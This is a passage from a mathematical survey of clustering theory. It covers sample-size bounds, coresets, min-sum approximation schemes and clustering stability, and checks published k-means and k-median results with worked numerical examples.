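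The factor √d appears because the squared length of a centre now counts only the coordinates present in each point, so the signed sum involves a separate random sum for every coordinate. Guan bounds the signed sum with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which gives a looser bound than necessary. The squares of a centre's coordinates add up to at most T², so the signed sum is at most T² times the largest of the d random sums. This replaces √d with √(2 log(d + 1)). In the example, the factor falls from 10 to 3.0 and the bound on the uniform deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.21.

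The bound holds even if the chance that an entry is missing depends on its value. But it applies to the modified loss, and the centres that minimise this loss may differ from the best centres for complete data. Suppose two clusters of equal weight lie far apart in the first coordinate and have the same standard normal distribution in the second, and each entry is missing with probability 1/2. Half of the points with a second coordinate lack the first. These points go to whichever centre is closer in the second coordinate, so the loss falls if the centres move apart there. If the centres have second coordinates t and −t, the average loss in that coordinate is 1 + t² − 0.80t, which is lowest at t = 0.40. The best centres for the modified loss are therefore 0.4 standard deviations from the cluster means, in opposite directions, and more data does not correct this.

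Guan's simulations show the same failure. With 10,000 points and centres that coincided in one of two coordinates, the error did not approach zero even when the centres were ten standard deviations apart in the other. Guan proves that the estimated centres converge to the complete-data centres if entries are missing completely at random and the true centres are far enough apart in every coordinate. For k equally heavy clusters in d coordinates, with entries present with probability q, a distance of (4 · √(k/q^d) + 2) cluster radii is enough. For two clusters in 100 coordinates with a tenth of the entries missing, that is about 1,100 radii. Smaller distances were enough in the simulations.

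### Sparse weights and ensembles

Sparse k-means gives each coordinate t a weight w_t ≥ 0 and maximises the weighted variance that the clusters explain:

E[ Σ_t w_t · (X_t − μ_t)² − min over j of Σ_t w_t · (X_t − c_jt)² ],

where μ is the population mean, the squared weights add up to at most 1 and the weights to at most s. A small s forces most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant coordinates. Kim and Lim use Maurer's contraction inequality to bound the excess risk, for coordinates between −M and M, by

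4√2 · sM² · (√k + 5k)/√n + 8sM² · √(2 log(1/δ)/n) + 2sM² · log(d/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The dimension enters only through a logarithm divided by n. For ten clusters and a million points, the first term is 0.30sM², while the explained variance itself can be at most sM².

For general dissimilarities, Kim and Lim combine Clémençon's reduction to disjoint pairs with division by cluster size. Their bound assumes that every cluster has mass at least p_0, and one of its terms is proportional to k/p_0². With ten equal clusters, that term has a factor of 4,000, and even with a million points the bound is more than ten times the largest possible value of the objective.

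Ensemble clustering combines m clusterings of the same data, for instance from runs with different starting points. For each pair of points, it records the share of clusterings that put them together, and it then clusters the resulting table. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Performance of Ensemble Clustering*, replace the loss by a spectral objective, the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of a normalized version of this table, divided by n. They assume a gap after the k-th eigenvalue and derive an excess risk of order

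√(log n/m) + 1/√n.

The first term reflects the limited number of clusterings, so more data alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues recommend m = √n, or 1,000 clusterings for a million points.

The small scale of their objective weakens the result. Normalizing by cluster size, as they define it, gives each clustering's table eigenvalues of at most 1, so the objective is at most k/n. For ten clusters and a million points, this limit is 0.00001, while the 1/√n part of their generalization bound is 0.018 at 99 per cent confidence. Measuring cluster sizes as shares of the sample would bring the objective to a useful scale. The table's entries could then be as large as one over the smallest cluster's share, but the proof assumes they are at most 1.

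### Min-sum clustering

When the data set is the whole population, there are no unseen points to mislabel, and every partition can be a candidate. Minimizing the pairwise criterion then becomes min-sum clustering, which divides n points into k clusters to minimize the sum of all distances within clusters. The difficulty is computational, because there are about n²/2 distances.

Karthik C. S., Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Fixed Parameter Sublinear Time Approximation Scheme for Metric Min-Sum Clustering*, motivate the criterion with two concentric rings. They say that it separates the rings and that k-means does not. Whether it does depends on the rings' radii and how many points each contains. If both contain equally many points and the inner ring has half the radius of the outer, separating them gives W = 0.48 in units of the outer radius. Cutting both in half through the middle gives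 0.39, so the criterion prefers the cut.

Their algorithm finds a clustering that costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum, for any distances that satisfy the triangle inequality. The number of operations is

n^(1 + o(1)) · 2^(2^(O(k log(k/ε)))),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. For fixed k and ε, the algorithm therefore reads a vanishing fraction of the distances. An earlier scheme needed time of order n^(3k), and another near-linear one handled only k = 2. The new result is theoretical, however. For two clusters and ε = 0.1, the second factor is 2^400 even if the hidden constant is 1.

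Fast algorithms for k-means rely on centres. A few points sampled from the dense part of a cluster have a mean close to the cluster's mean, and once the algorithms have the means, they assign each point to the nearest one. Centres also help with min-sum clustering when distances are squared Euclidean, because the sum over pairs in a cluster equals the cluster's size times the sum of squared distances to its mean. An algorithm then needs only approximate centres and cluster sizes.

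For general distances, the sum of distances to the best centre does not determine the sum over pairs. For example, suppose one cluster has 101 points, all at distance 1 from each other. A second cluster also has 101 points, but one is at distance 1 from the rest, which are at distance 2 from each other. The distances to the best centre add up to 100 in both clusters, but the distances over all ordered pairs add up to 10,100 in the first and 20,000 in the second.

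Karthik C. S. and colleagues replace the centre with the uniform distribution on the cluster. The distance from x to this "centre" is the average distance from x to the cluster's points. Summing these distances over all points x in the cluster and multiplying by the cluster's size gives the pairwise cost exactly. But this centre does not minimise the sum of distances, so approximating it can make the estimated cost too low as well as too high. The dense part of a cluster may also represent its outlying points poorly, and uniform sampling can miss small clusters altogether.

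The algorithm therefore uses sampled points only as approximate centres. It favours points far from those already chosen but excludes the most distant ones. It tries several cutoffs for this exclusion, so that at least one of the resulting sets represents every cluster. For each set, it tries many combinations of approximate cluster sizes and costs. It assigns the outlying points first, then merges clusters that are too close together to distinguish using approximate centres. It splits each merged group by maximising the distances between the parts, a problem for which Karthik C. S. and colleagues developed a separate sublinear method. Finally, it estimates the cost of every candidate clustering using about n/ε² operations and returns the one with the lowest estimate.

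Karthik C. S. and colleagues also prove that a comparable algorithm for k-median is unlikely to exist, even for k = 2. Their proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that no algorithm for logical satisfiability is substantially faster than exhaustive search. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm running in time n^(2 − ε), for any fixed ε > 0, can approximate the optimal cost arbitrarily well when there are n possible centres and a number of points proportional to log n.

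## Clustering a large data set from a random sample

A data set of a billion points has about 5 · 10^17 pairwise distances, far too many to compute. Uniform convergence justifies clustering only a random sample and then assigning every other point to the nearest of the resulting centres. The full data set of N points is then the population, R(C) is the average cost of C over all N points, and the sample consists of n independent uniform draws from them. The earlier bounds apply unchanged, and those for points in a ball do not contain N. OPT denotes the lowest risk that k centres can reach on the full data.

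Even on the sample, no known efficient algorithm finds the exact minimizer. An α-approximation algorithm guarantees a clustering whose cost is at most α times the lowest possible. The poor local minimum on MacQueen's rectangle, for instance, costs 1.21 times the lowest possible. In general metric spaces, where distances need only satisfy the triangle inequality, efficient algorithms achieve a constant α for k-median. However, *Sublinear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Clustering via Random Sampling* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2006) cites a proof that getting within a factor of 1 + 2/e, about 1.74, is NP-hard.

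### An approximate minimizer on the sample

Suppose the uniform deviation is at most ε, and an α-approximation algorithm run on the sample returns the centres C_A. Their sample cost is at most α times the lowest sample cost, which is no higher than R_n(C_opt). Hence

R(C_A) ≤ R_n(C_A) + ε ≤ α · R_n(C_opt) + ε ≤ α · (OPT + ε) + ε = α · OPT + (1 + α)ε.

The algorithm's approximation ratio α carries over from the sample to the full data, with an additive error of (1 + α)ε from sampling. The average of R_n(C_opt) over samples is OPT, so the expected risk is at most α · OPT plus only the expected supremum of R(C) − R_n(C). For k-means in the unit ball with ten centres, a million sampled points and α = 2, the bound is 2 · OPT + 0.06, whether the data set has a billion points or a trillion.

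Ben-David states the result as α · OPT + ε, but the proof gives an additive error of (1 + α)ε. Reducing that error to ε requires a uniform deviation of at most ε/(1 + α), which takes about (1 + α)² times as many points, or nine times as many when α = 2.

### How large the sample must be

Mishra, Oblinger and Pitt (2001), in *Sublinear Time Approximate Clustering*, used this argument for k-median. A general metric space has no grid of possible centres, so they considered only data points. That leaves at most N^k candidate sets of centres, and Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound gives a sample size proportional to k log N. If no distance exceeds 1 and there are ten centres, a uniform deviation of 0.05 at 99 per cent confidence requires about 42,500 sampled points for a data set of a billion points and about 56,300 for a trillion.

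Ben-David replaced log N by log n. If the centres must be sample points, a candidate is a choice of k positions in the sample. The other n − k draws are independent of the k draws that serve as centres, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and there are only n^k choices to cover. (The centres' own losses are zero, which changes the sample average by at most k/n.) The deviation is then at most about

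√( (k log n + log(1/δ)) / (2(n − k)) ),

and in the same example about 21,000 points are enough for any N.

Restricting the centres to sample points increases the k-median objective on the sample by a factor of at most 2 and the k-means objective by a factor of at most 4. Suppose a cluster in the sample has best centre c, and let s be the cluster's point nearest to c. For any point x in the cluster, the distance from x to s is at most the distance from x to c plus the distance from c to s. Since s is the nearest point to c, the distance from c to s is no larger than the distance from x to c. Moving the centre from c to s therefore at most doubles each distance, and at most quadruples the squared distances used in k-means.

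In a Hilbert space, Ben-David avoids this factor by using averages of t sample points as centres. By a lemma of Maurey, every point in the convex hull of the sample is within M/√t of some such average, where M is the largest distance in the data. The union bound now covers n^(kt) choices of centres, so a larger t reduces the approximation error but increases the sampling error. With M = 1, ten centres and a million points, the best t is about 120, and the two errors add up to about 0.18.

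Czumaj and Sohler reduced the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε by proving less than uniform convergence. Their argument has three steps.

1. The best centres for the full data do not cost much more on the sample than they should.
2. The sample therefore contains k points that would serve as fairly cheap centres, so the algorithm returns centres with a low sample cost.
3. No set of k sample points that is bad on the full data has a sample cost that low.

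This argument does not require accurate estimates for bad clusterings. The estimated objective value of a bad clustering may be far below the true value, as long as it is not below the threshold in the third step.

This weaker requirement needs fewer sample points because losses with a small average also fluctuate little. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1 and have mean 0.01, and we want at most a one-in-a-million chance that the sample average falls below 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 276,000 points, while Chernoff's inequality, which bounds errors relative to the mean, requires about 11,000. To cover all bad clusterings, Czumaj and Sohler sum over the N^k possible sets of centres, but weight each set by the small probability that all its centres are in the sample. This again leaves about n^k cases.

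The table gives the sample sizes for k-median, up to logarithmic factors. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, is the loss in the approximation ratio that the user accepts.

| Result | Space | Order of the sample size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Any metric | (αM/ε)² · (k log N + log(1/δ)) | 2α · OPT + ε |
| Mishra and colleagues | Euclidean, d dimensions | (αM/ε)² · (kd + log(1/δ)) | α · OPT + ε |
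| Ben-David | Any metric | (M/ε)² · k, for fixed α and δ | 2α · OPT + ε |
| Czumaj and Sohler | Any metric | αM/(εβ²) · (k + α log(1/δ)) | 2(α + β) · OPT + ε |
| Czumaj and Sohler | Euclidean, d dimensions | αM/(εβ²) · (kd + log(1/δ)) | (α + β) · OPT + ε |

The last two rows save data only if β is not too small. To keep the total error beyond 2α · OPT to about ε, a user must set β to about ε/OPT. The lemmas behind the theorem then give a sample size of order α · k · M · OPT/ε², which is smaller than k(M/ε)² to the extent that OPT is smaller than M. In Euclidean space, the chaining bound of Bucarelli and colleagues later gave a sample size of k(M/ε)², up to logarithms, without the dimension or the factor of 2.

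Czumaj and Sohler also cover min-sum clustering, through a related problem called balanced k-median, in which a cluster's cost is its size times the sum of the distances from its points to its centre. This is within a factor of 2 of the min-sum cost. The best partition for given centres does not simply assign each point to the nearest centre, so they sort the clusterings of the sample by their cluster sizes and compare each with a partition of the full data in the same proportions. The sample size is again independent of N, but it grows as k³M²/ε². The sample yields only the centres and approximate cluster sizes, and computing the partition itself takes time of order Nk + k^2.5 · √N.

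### What an additive error permits

All these guarantees allow an additive error, measured on the scale of the largest distance, so they are weak when OPT is smaller than ε. Suppose ten equal clusters lie in the unit ball, each with a radius of 0.01, and the centres of two of them are 0.5 apart. The optimal k-means risk is at most 0.0001. Serving those two clusters with one centre midway between them raises the risk by about 0.0125, to more than 100 times the optimum. With a million sampled points, the bound on the excess risk is 0.06, which permits this mistake. Rescaling the data does not help, because the additive error scales with them.

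Some additive error is unavoidable. Czumaj and Sohler consider a cluster of N/(100n) points at distance M from everything else. A sample of n points misses this cluster 99 per cent of the time. Leaving it without a centre adds M/(100n) to the average cost, even when the cost of the other points is almost zero. An additive error of ε therefore requires a sample of order at least M/ε, so the linear dependence on 1/ε in their bound is the best possible.

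A relative guarantee bounds the risk by a constant times OPT, with no additive term. Mettu and Plaxton (2004), in *Optimal Time Bounds for Approximate Clustering*, proved that any randomized algorithm with such a guarantee for k-median needs time of order Nk when the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance is large enough compared with N/k. Ben-David points out that this bound does not apply if the guarantee allows an additive ε, because the algorithm can then ignore differences between points that are very close together.

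Algorithms can do better when every cluster has a reasonable size. Huang, Jiang and Lou (2023), in *The Power of Uniform Sampling for k-Median*, call a data set β-balanced if every cluster in some optimal solution contains at least a β/k fraction of the points. (This β is unrelated to the one in the table. It makes p_min, the mass of the lightest cluster, at least β/k.) They prove that any algorithm with a constant approximation ratio for two centres must examine on the order of 1/β points. The hard case is the rare far point from the discussion of heavy tails, which here forms a cluster by itself.

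### Strong, stable and weak coresets

Let Q be a subset of the data and R_Q(C) the average cost of C on Q. A coreset is a small Q that can stand in for the full data, and its relative guarantee can take three forms.

- Q is a strong ε-coreset if R_Q(C) is between (1 − ε)R(C) and (1 + ε)R(C) for every C.
- Q is a stable (ε, η)-coreset if, for every pair C_1 and C_2, R_Q(C_1) ≤ (1 + ε)R_Q(C_2) implies R(C_1) ≤ (1 + η)R(C_2).
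- Q is a weak (ε, η)-coreset if every C whose cost on Q is within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest has a cost on the full data of at most (1 + η) · OPT.

A strong coreset guarantees uniform convergence with a relative error. A stable coreset preserves only the order of costs, and a weak coreset preserves only near-optimality. Every stable coreset is also weak, which follows from setting C_2 = C_opt.

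*Stable coresets* (Carmel and Krauthgamer, 2025) introduced the middle standard because weak coresets can fail when the user restricts the centres, as when a company must choose its depots from existing sites. The best permitted centres may be far from optimal among all possible centres, and a weak coreset guarantees nothing about them. A stable coreset ranks all pairs correctly up to the factor 1 + η, so it also ranks the permitted ones correctly, even if the restriction is unknown when the sample is drawn.

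A uniform sample is not always a strong coreset, because it can miss a rare, distant point that dominates the cost of some set of centers C. Since that point could be anywhere in the data, no method can guarantee a strong coreset without reading all of it.

Sensitivity sampling reads the whole data set. The sensitivity of a point is the largest share of the total cost that it can account for under any set C of k centres. The method draws points with probability proportional to an upper bound on their sensitivity. It weights each drawn point by the inverse of that probability, up to a constant factor, so that the weighted cost is correct on average for every C. Suppose 999,999 points lie at 0 and one at 1,000, with k = 2. When both centres are at 0, the distant point accounts for the whole cost, so its sensitivity is 1. The points at 0 have sensitivity 1/999,999 each, which also adds up to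 1. Half of all draws therefore pick the distant point, and the probability that 20 draws all miss it is about one in a million, whereas a uniform sample of 20 points almost never contains it.

Strong coresets can be small. Bucarelli and colleagues cite a size of about k^1.5/ε² for k-means, up to logarithmic factors. For ten clusters and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,200 points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The slow step is computing the sensitivities, which takes at least one pass over all N points.

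Sampling with unequal probabilities can also do harm if the probabilities depend on the wrong quantity. Chen, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Provably faster randomized and quantum algorithms for k-means clustering via uniform sampling*, examine sampling in proportion to the squared length ‖x‖², which earlier fast algorithms used. If half of the data is at −1 and half at 100, eight uniform draws contain both clusters with probability 99 per cent, but sampling by squared length takes about 46,000 draws to find the cluster at −1 with the same probability. Shifting every point by the same amount would change the squared lengths, and therefore the sampling probabilities, without changing the clustering problem.

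Their own algorithm draws a fresh uniform sample for each round of Lloyd's alternating procedure. Let φ be the average squared distance from a point to the mean of its current cluster. With probability at least 9/10, the new centres deviate from those of a full round by at most ε in root mean square, weighted by cluster size, if the sample has at least

(N/size of the smallest cluster) · max( 40φ/ε², 8 log(20k) )

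points. For ten equal clusters and a deviation of a tenth of √φ, that is 40,000 points per round. The guarantee covers one round only, so it does not prevent the procedure from ending at a poor local minimum.

### One centre

For k-means with a single centre, Carmel and Krauthgamer (2026), in *Coresets for k-Means*, determined how many uniform draws each standard needs. Let μ be the mean of the full data, V = R(μ) the lowest possible risk, and Δ the vector from μ to the sample mean. The proof starts from the identity behind the localization argument for fast rates:

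[R(c) − R(μ)] − [R_Q(c) − R_Q(μ)] = 2⟨c − μ, Δ⟩.

The sample enters the right-hand side only through Δ, so a single bound on the length of Δ covers all centres at once, without nets or Rademacher complexity. Since 2ab ≤ εa² + b²/ε for any numbers a and b,

|2⟨c − μ, Δ⟩| ≤ ε‖c − μ‖² + ‖Δ‖²/ε.

If ‖Δ‖² is at most ε²V, the right-hand side is at most ε(‖c − μ‖² + V), which equals εR(c). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds t times its mean with probability at most 1/t. Since the mean of ‖Δ‖² is V/n, ‖Δ‖² exceeds ε²V with probability at most 1/(nε²), which is δ/2 when n = 2/(δε²).

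The definition of a stable coreset also allows some slack on the sample side. To control it, we need R_Q(μ) not to be too large. By Markov's inequality, R_Q(μ) ≤ 2V/δ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Together, the two conditions make the sample a stable (δε/2, 4ε)-coreset with probability at least 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sample size n is 2/(0.1 · 0.0025) = 8,000, whatever the number of data points or the dimension. With probability at least 90 per cent, if one centre's cost on the sample is no higher than another's, its cost on the full data is at most 20 per cent higher than the other's. The proof gives a somewhat stronger guarantee when, as here, the comparison on the sample allows no slack. It then needs only the condition on Δ, which fails in at most 5 per cent of samples, and the factor is (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or about 1.105.

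That last factor is almost exact. Two centres at equal distances on opposite sides of the sample mean have the same cost on the sample, but if ‖Δ‖ is 0.05 · √V, their costs on the full data differ by a factor of 1.105 for some such pairs.

The result needs no assumption about heavy tails, although the sample may give a very poor estimate of the risk. For example, if one point in 8,000 lies far away, the rest lie at 0, and the sample misses the far point, then the centre 0 has zero risk on the sample. But 0 is still an excellent choice, because its true risk exceeds V by only about one part in 8,000.

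A weak coreset requires only ‖Δ‖² ≤ εV, so 2/(δε) points are enough, or 400 in the example. Carmel and Krauthgamer prove matching lower bounds of order 1/(δε²) for stable coresets and 1/(δε) for weak ones. Finding a good centre therefore takes fewer points than ranking all centres, by a factor of order 1/ε. The lower bounds also show that the factor 1/δ is unavoidable for both.

The same theorem covers 1-median, the problem of finding one centre with the lowest average distance, because some distances equal squared distances between points in another space. For example, the whole number x can be represented by a vector with x ones followed by zeros. The numbers 2 and 4 become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), whose squared distance is 2, the same as |2 − 4|. Similar representations exist for Euclidean distance, the sum of absolute coordinate differences, and the Kendall-tau distance between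 rankings. Most points in the new space, such as (½, ½, ½, ½), represent no number, so the centres must come from a restricted set, which stable coresets allow.

Earlier sample-size bounds for 1-median included a logarithmic factor that the new bound does not. The 2025 paper gave a bound of order (log d)/ε² for sums of coordinate differences. For Euclidean distance, *Optimal Stable Coresets for Geometric Median via Uniform Sampling* (Carmel, Krauthgamer and Petruschka, 2026) gave a bound of order (log(1/ε))/ε² for a success probability of 4/5. Up to logarithms, weak and stable coresets for 1-median require the same order of sample size, so 1-median does not have the gap found for k-means.

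### Balanced clusters and two or more centres

With several centres, minimizing the sample cost can give a poor solution even when the data are balanced. Huang and colleagues prove that the sample may have to be proportional to N for its exact k-median solution to work well on the full data. For example, suppose a billion points lie half at 0 and half at 1, except for 100,000 outliers at distance 6,000, all in perpendicular directions. With k = 2, the best centres are 0 and 1, and the outliers make the average cost 0.6. A sample of 10,000 points contains at least one outlier 63 per cent of the time. The sample's best solution then gives an outlier its own centre, because this lowers the average sample cost by 6,000/10,000 = 0.6 and raises it by only about 0.5 for the points at 0 and 1, which must share the other centre. On the full data, that solution has an average cost of 1.1, which is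 83 per cent above the optimum.

Huang and colleagues therefore search only among centres whose clusters each contain at least a fraction β/(2k) of the sample. They prove that a sample of k²/(βε³) points, up to logarithmic factors, is then enough to find centres whose k-median cost is within a factor 1 + ε of OPT, with probability 0.9 and in any dimension. The size constraint forces any near-optimal solution on the sample to lie close to the best centres for the full data. This limits how much the two solutions' losses can differ at any single point, so a chaining argument over a net of loss differences applies.

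In their experiments, Huang and colleagues ran an ordinary k-median algorithm without the constraint. The solutions were fairly balanced anyway, and most of the real data sets were balanced for small k. For larger k, 1/β rose to about 100, but accuracy fell little, if at all.

Carmel and Krauthgamer obtain stable coresets for k-means with two or more centres, but they need a second assumption. A data set is ρ-separated if the lowest risk with k centres is at most ρ² times the lowest risk with k − 1. This formalizes the elbow method, in which a user raises k until a further centre no longer reduces the cost much. Their theorem concerns all sets of centres whose cost is within a factor γ of the optimum, on the sample or on the full data. If

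ρ² ≤ βδ/(576γk),

a uniform sample of order k²γ/(βε²δ²) preserves the order of their costs up to a factor of 1 + O(ε), with probability at least 1 − δ. If, in addition, the kurtosis of every cluster is at most K, a sample of order k²K/(βε²δ) preserves the costs themselves to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The separation condition is then weaker, ρ² ≤ β/(120γk).

The separation condition requires the optimal centres to be so far apart that any good solution has exactly one centre near each of them. If every point stayed with its original cluster, the argument for a single centre could be repeated in each cluster. The remaining error comes from points that switch to another centre, and these must lie at least a quarter of the way from their own centre to the nearest other one. Carmel and Krauthgamer bound this error with symmetrization and Maurer's contraction inequality. The resulting functions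 contain squared lengths of the centres' displacements, and adding one coordinate for each squared length makes the functions linear, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality completes the proof.

Few data sets come close to meeting the condition. For k = 10, δ = 0.1, γ = 1 and equal clusters, ρ² must be below about 0.00002. Merging two such clusters whose centres are D apart raises the risk by 0.05 · D², so D must be more than 1,000 times the root-mean-square distance of a point from its own centre. At that distance, almost any method would find the clusters. The theorem for preserving the costs themselves requires about 155 times that distance. The required sample sizes are also impractically large. With the constants in the proof, preserving the order of costs to within 44 per cent takes about 29 trillion points in this example.

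Compared with the result of Huang and colleagues, the theorem covers k-means as well as k-median, improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε³ to 1/ε², and does not constrain the cluster sizes on the sample. Separation on this scale is rare in real data, so the k-median result makes the more plausible assumption there.

### Uniform against sensitivity sampling in practice

Carmel and Krauthgamer compared uniform and sensitivity sampling on three public data sets. In the first experiment, they looked for a single median of 2.82 million New York taxi trips with 16 attributes, using the sum of coordinate differences as the distance. The two methods were about equally accurate for samples of 200 to 1,000 points, averaged over 20 runs. With both, the error in ranking pairs of centres was roughly ten times the excess cost of the best sample centre. Drawing 500 points took 0.03 milliseconds with uniform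 sampling and 2,160 milliseconds with sensitivity sampling.

The second experiment tested k-means costs on 581,012 forest cover records, with 7 and 35 centres, and on 2.45 million census records, with 10 and 50. Uniform sampling again had errors comparable to those of sensitivity sampling and of a faster method called lightweight coresets. With the larger number of centres on each data set, the three methods took the following times to draw 1,000 points.

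| Data set | Uniform (ms) | Lightweight coresets (ms) | Sensitivity sampling (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover, k = 35 | 0.05 | 90 | 20,000 |
| Census, k = 50 | 0.05 | 900 | 127,000 |

The theorems for several centres do not explain this accuracy. The measured ρ² was at least 0.866 for every k, so adding the last centre reduced the cost by at most 13.4 per cent, but the stable-coreset theorem requires a reduction of more than 99.99 per cent. A more likely reason is the low kurtosis, which was below 5 on all the data sets. Without rare distant points that dominate the cost, sensitivity sampling has little advantage.

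The second experiment was also a mild test. It measured the largest error over 5,000 candidate sets of centres, each made up of k random data points, so the maximum over all sets may be higher. Random centres also usually have high costs. With good centres, a few outlying points may contribute a larger share of the cost, which would make it harder to estimate from a small sample.

Carmel and Krauthgamer acknowledge that the coreset literature has generally dismissed uniform sampling as a way to build strong coresets, in theory and in practice, and they cite a 2022 empirical evaluation of k-means coresets by Schwiegelshohn and Sheikh-Omar as an example. The theoretical objection is hard to answer because sensitivity sampling has a guarantee for every data set, while a user of uniform sampling has to assume that no small, distant cluster matters and may be unable to tell from the sample if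 that assumption is wrong. Carmel and Krauthgamer reply that practitioners routinely treat very small groups as outliers rather than clusters.

That reply is reasonable for customer types or colour palettes, but not for fraud detection, where the small group may be what the user is looking for. A cluster with one point in 10,000 is missing from 45 per cent of uniform samples of 8,000 points. On the taxi data, avoiding that risk with sensitivity sampling took about two seconds. Uniform sampling is easier to justify when the data are too large to read in full, or when an algorithm needs a new sample at every step.

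## What a low risk says about the clusters found

A small excess risk means that no other set of k centres would do much better on the population. A uniform bound alone does not show that a second sample would give nearly the same centres, that k is the right number of clusters, or that the groups exist in the data regardless of the method used, though users of k-means often draw these conclusions from a small excess risk.

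### Similar costs, different centres

On MacQueen's uniform disc with k = 2, the best pair of centres can lie on any diameter. By rotational symmetry, the line that divides a sample's two clusters is equally likely to point in any direction, however large the sample is. Two analysts with independent samples therefore get lines that cross at a random angle. Even with the cluster labels matched as well as possible, their clusterings disagree on a quarter of the population on average, and on up to half. Both clusterings nevertheless have a risk close to the optimum, which is 0.32 for a disc of radius 1.

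We need identifiability to conclude that a low risk puts the centres near the optimal ones. This means that for every distance h > 0, any set of centres further than h from the optimal set has a risk at least g(h) > 0 above the minimum. The excess risk of the sample's centres is at most 2Δ_n, so once 2Δ_n falls below g(h), they lie within h of the optimal ones. Guan notes, in proving consistency, that for bounded data identifiability follows if the optimal set is unique. Otherwise, some sequence of sets of centres would stay further than h from the optimal set while their risk fell to the minimum. A subsequence would converge, and by continuity its limit would be a second optimal set.

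This argument gives no value for g(h). Under a margin condition, g(h) is at least a positive constant times h² near the optimum, so a bound on the excess risk implies a bound on the distance.

Rakhlin and Caponnetto, in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, asked how much of a sample can change before the clustering does. They measure the distance between two clusterings by the average absolute difference between their losses. If the minimizer is unique, all near-minimizers are close to it, and two large samples give similar clusterings even if they share no points. With several minimizers, or infinitely many as on the disc, the clusterings still agree if the number of replaced points grows more slowly than √n, but replacing on the order of √n points can change the result.

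In one example, a single centre must sit on one of two equally likely points, so it goes to the one that holds most of the sample. In half of all samples of a million points, the majority leads by fewer than 675, and replacing 338 well-chosen points in those samples is enough to move the centre. Correcting a few records is therefore usually harmless, even when a fresh sample would give a different answer.

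Rakhlin and Caponnetto also prove that close losses imply close centres if the density is bounded below by a positive constant. The bound on the distance between the centres is proportional to the (d + 2)-th root of the difference in loss. In ten dimensions, the difference in loss must be 4,096 times smaller to halve the bound.

The optimal set of centres can also be unique by only a very small margin. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) considers the uniform distribution on the two intervals [0, 4] and [12, 16], with k = 3. One interval gets two centres and the other gets one, so the sets {2, 13, 15} and {1, 3, 14} are equally good. If the left interval has 49 per cent of the mass instead of 50, only the first set is optimal. Its risk is 0.82, and the other set's is 0.02 higher. As in the three-centre example, a sample of moderate size can lead to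 the wrong choice. With 10,000 points, this happens about 10 per cent of the time. The elementary bound on the expected excess risk, 6kT²/√n with T = 8, falls below 0.02 only at 3.3 billion points.

### Choosing k by penalized risk

Because an extra centre lowers the optimal risk, minimizing risk cannot select k. Learning theory suggests adding a penalty for sampling error. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] shows what this does. The best k centres are the midpoints of k equal intervals, and their risk is 1/(12k²). With √(k/n) as an illustrative penalty, the quantity to minimize is

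1/(12k²) + √(k/n).

It is lowest near k = (√n/3)^(2/5). This gives 4 clusters for 10,000 points and 10 for a million, although the data contain no groups. The selected k grows in proportion to n^(1/5).

The same thing happens when the data contain groups. If we shrink the two equally heavy intervals above to fit into [0, 1], the rule selects the correct 2 clusters for 10,000 points but 6 for a million.

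The number of clusters chosen also depends on the constant in the penalty. For data on [0, 1], the elementary bound on the excess risk is 1.5k/√n. Using this bound as the penalty on the uniform data gives 2 clusters instead of 4 for 10,000 points, and 5 instead of 10 for a million.

Testing on new data doesn't help either. If all 10,000 sample points served as centres, the expected squared distance from a new point to the nearest centre would be about 1/(2n²), a million times smaller than the risk of the best four centres. The penalty guards against an error that hardly occurs here. Using the penalty is reasonable for an engineer who wants a codebook with a guaranteed distortion, since it stops adding code points when the guarantee stops improving. But the number of code points it selects is one that gives a good compression, which need not be the number of groups.

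### Stability as a test of k

Many practitioners choose k by checking whether different samples give the same clusters. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. For each k, the user makes several perturbed copies of the data, for instance by drawing subsamples or adding noise, and clusters each copy. The instability is the average disagreement between pairs of these clusterings, and the user picks the k with the lowest instability. The perturbation strength is hard to set, because a strong perturbation destroys the structure and a weak one makes every k look stable.

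The intuition comes from examples such as four round clusters at the corners of a square. With k = 2, some samples lead to a horizontal cut and others to a vertical one. With k = 5, the algorithm splits one of the four clusters, and which one varies with the sample. With k = 4, it finds the same clusters every time.

Ben-David and colleagues showed that this intuition depends on the symmetry of the square. If the optimal clustering is unique, then for any small η there is an ε such that every clustering with an excess risk below ε disagrees with the optimal one by less than η. By uniform convergence, the minimizer on a large sample has an excess risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The clusterings from two samples are therefore usually both within η of the optimum, and their expected disagreement is at most 2(η + δ). Since η and δ can be made arbitrarily small as n grows, the expected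 disagreement tends to zero, whether or not k is the right number of clusters.

Symmetry can make clustering unstable. If a reflection leaves the distribution unchanged but turns each optimal clustering into a different one, the disagreement between clusterings from two independent samples does not vanish as the samples grow, because a sample and its mirror image are equally likely and lead to mirror-image clusterings. The proof assumes finitely many optimal clusterings. The disc has infinitely many, but the rotation argument gives the same conclusion there. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that k-means is unstable whenever there are several optimal solutions. Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007) proved this in *Stability of K-Means Clustering* for distributions on finitely many points, where stability depends only on the number of optimal solutions.

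Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so with enough data every k should look stable. Every k is also stable for the uniform distribution on [0, 1], because its best clustering is unique for every k. On the two intervals, k = 3 is unstable when the weights are equal and stable when they are 49 and 51 per cent, although the natural number of clusters is 2 in both cases.

### How fast the disagreement vanishes

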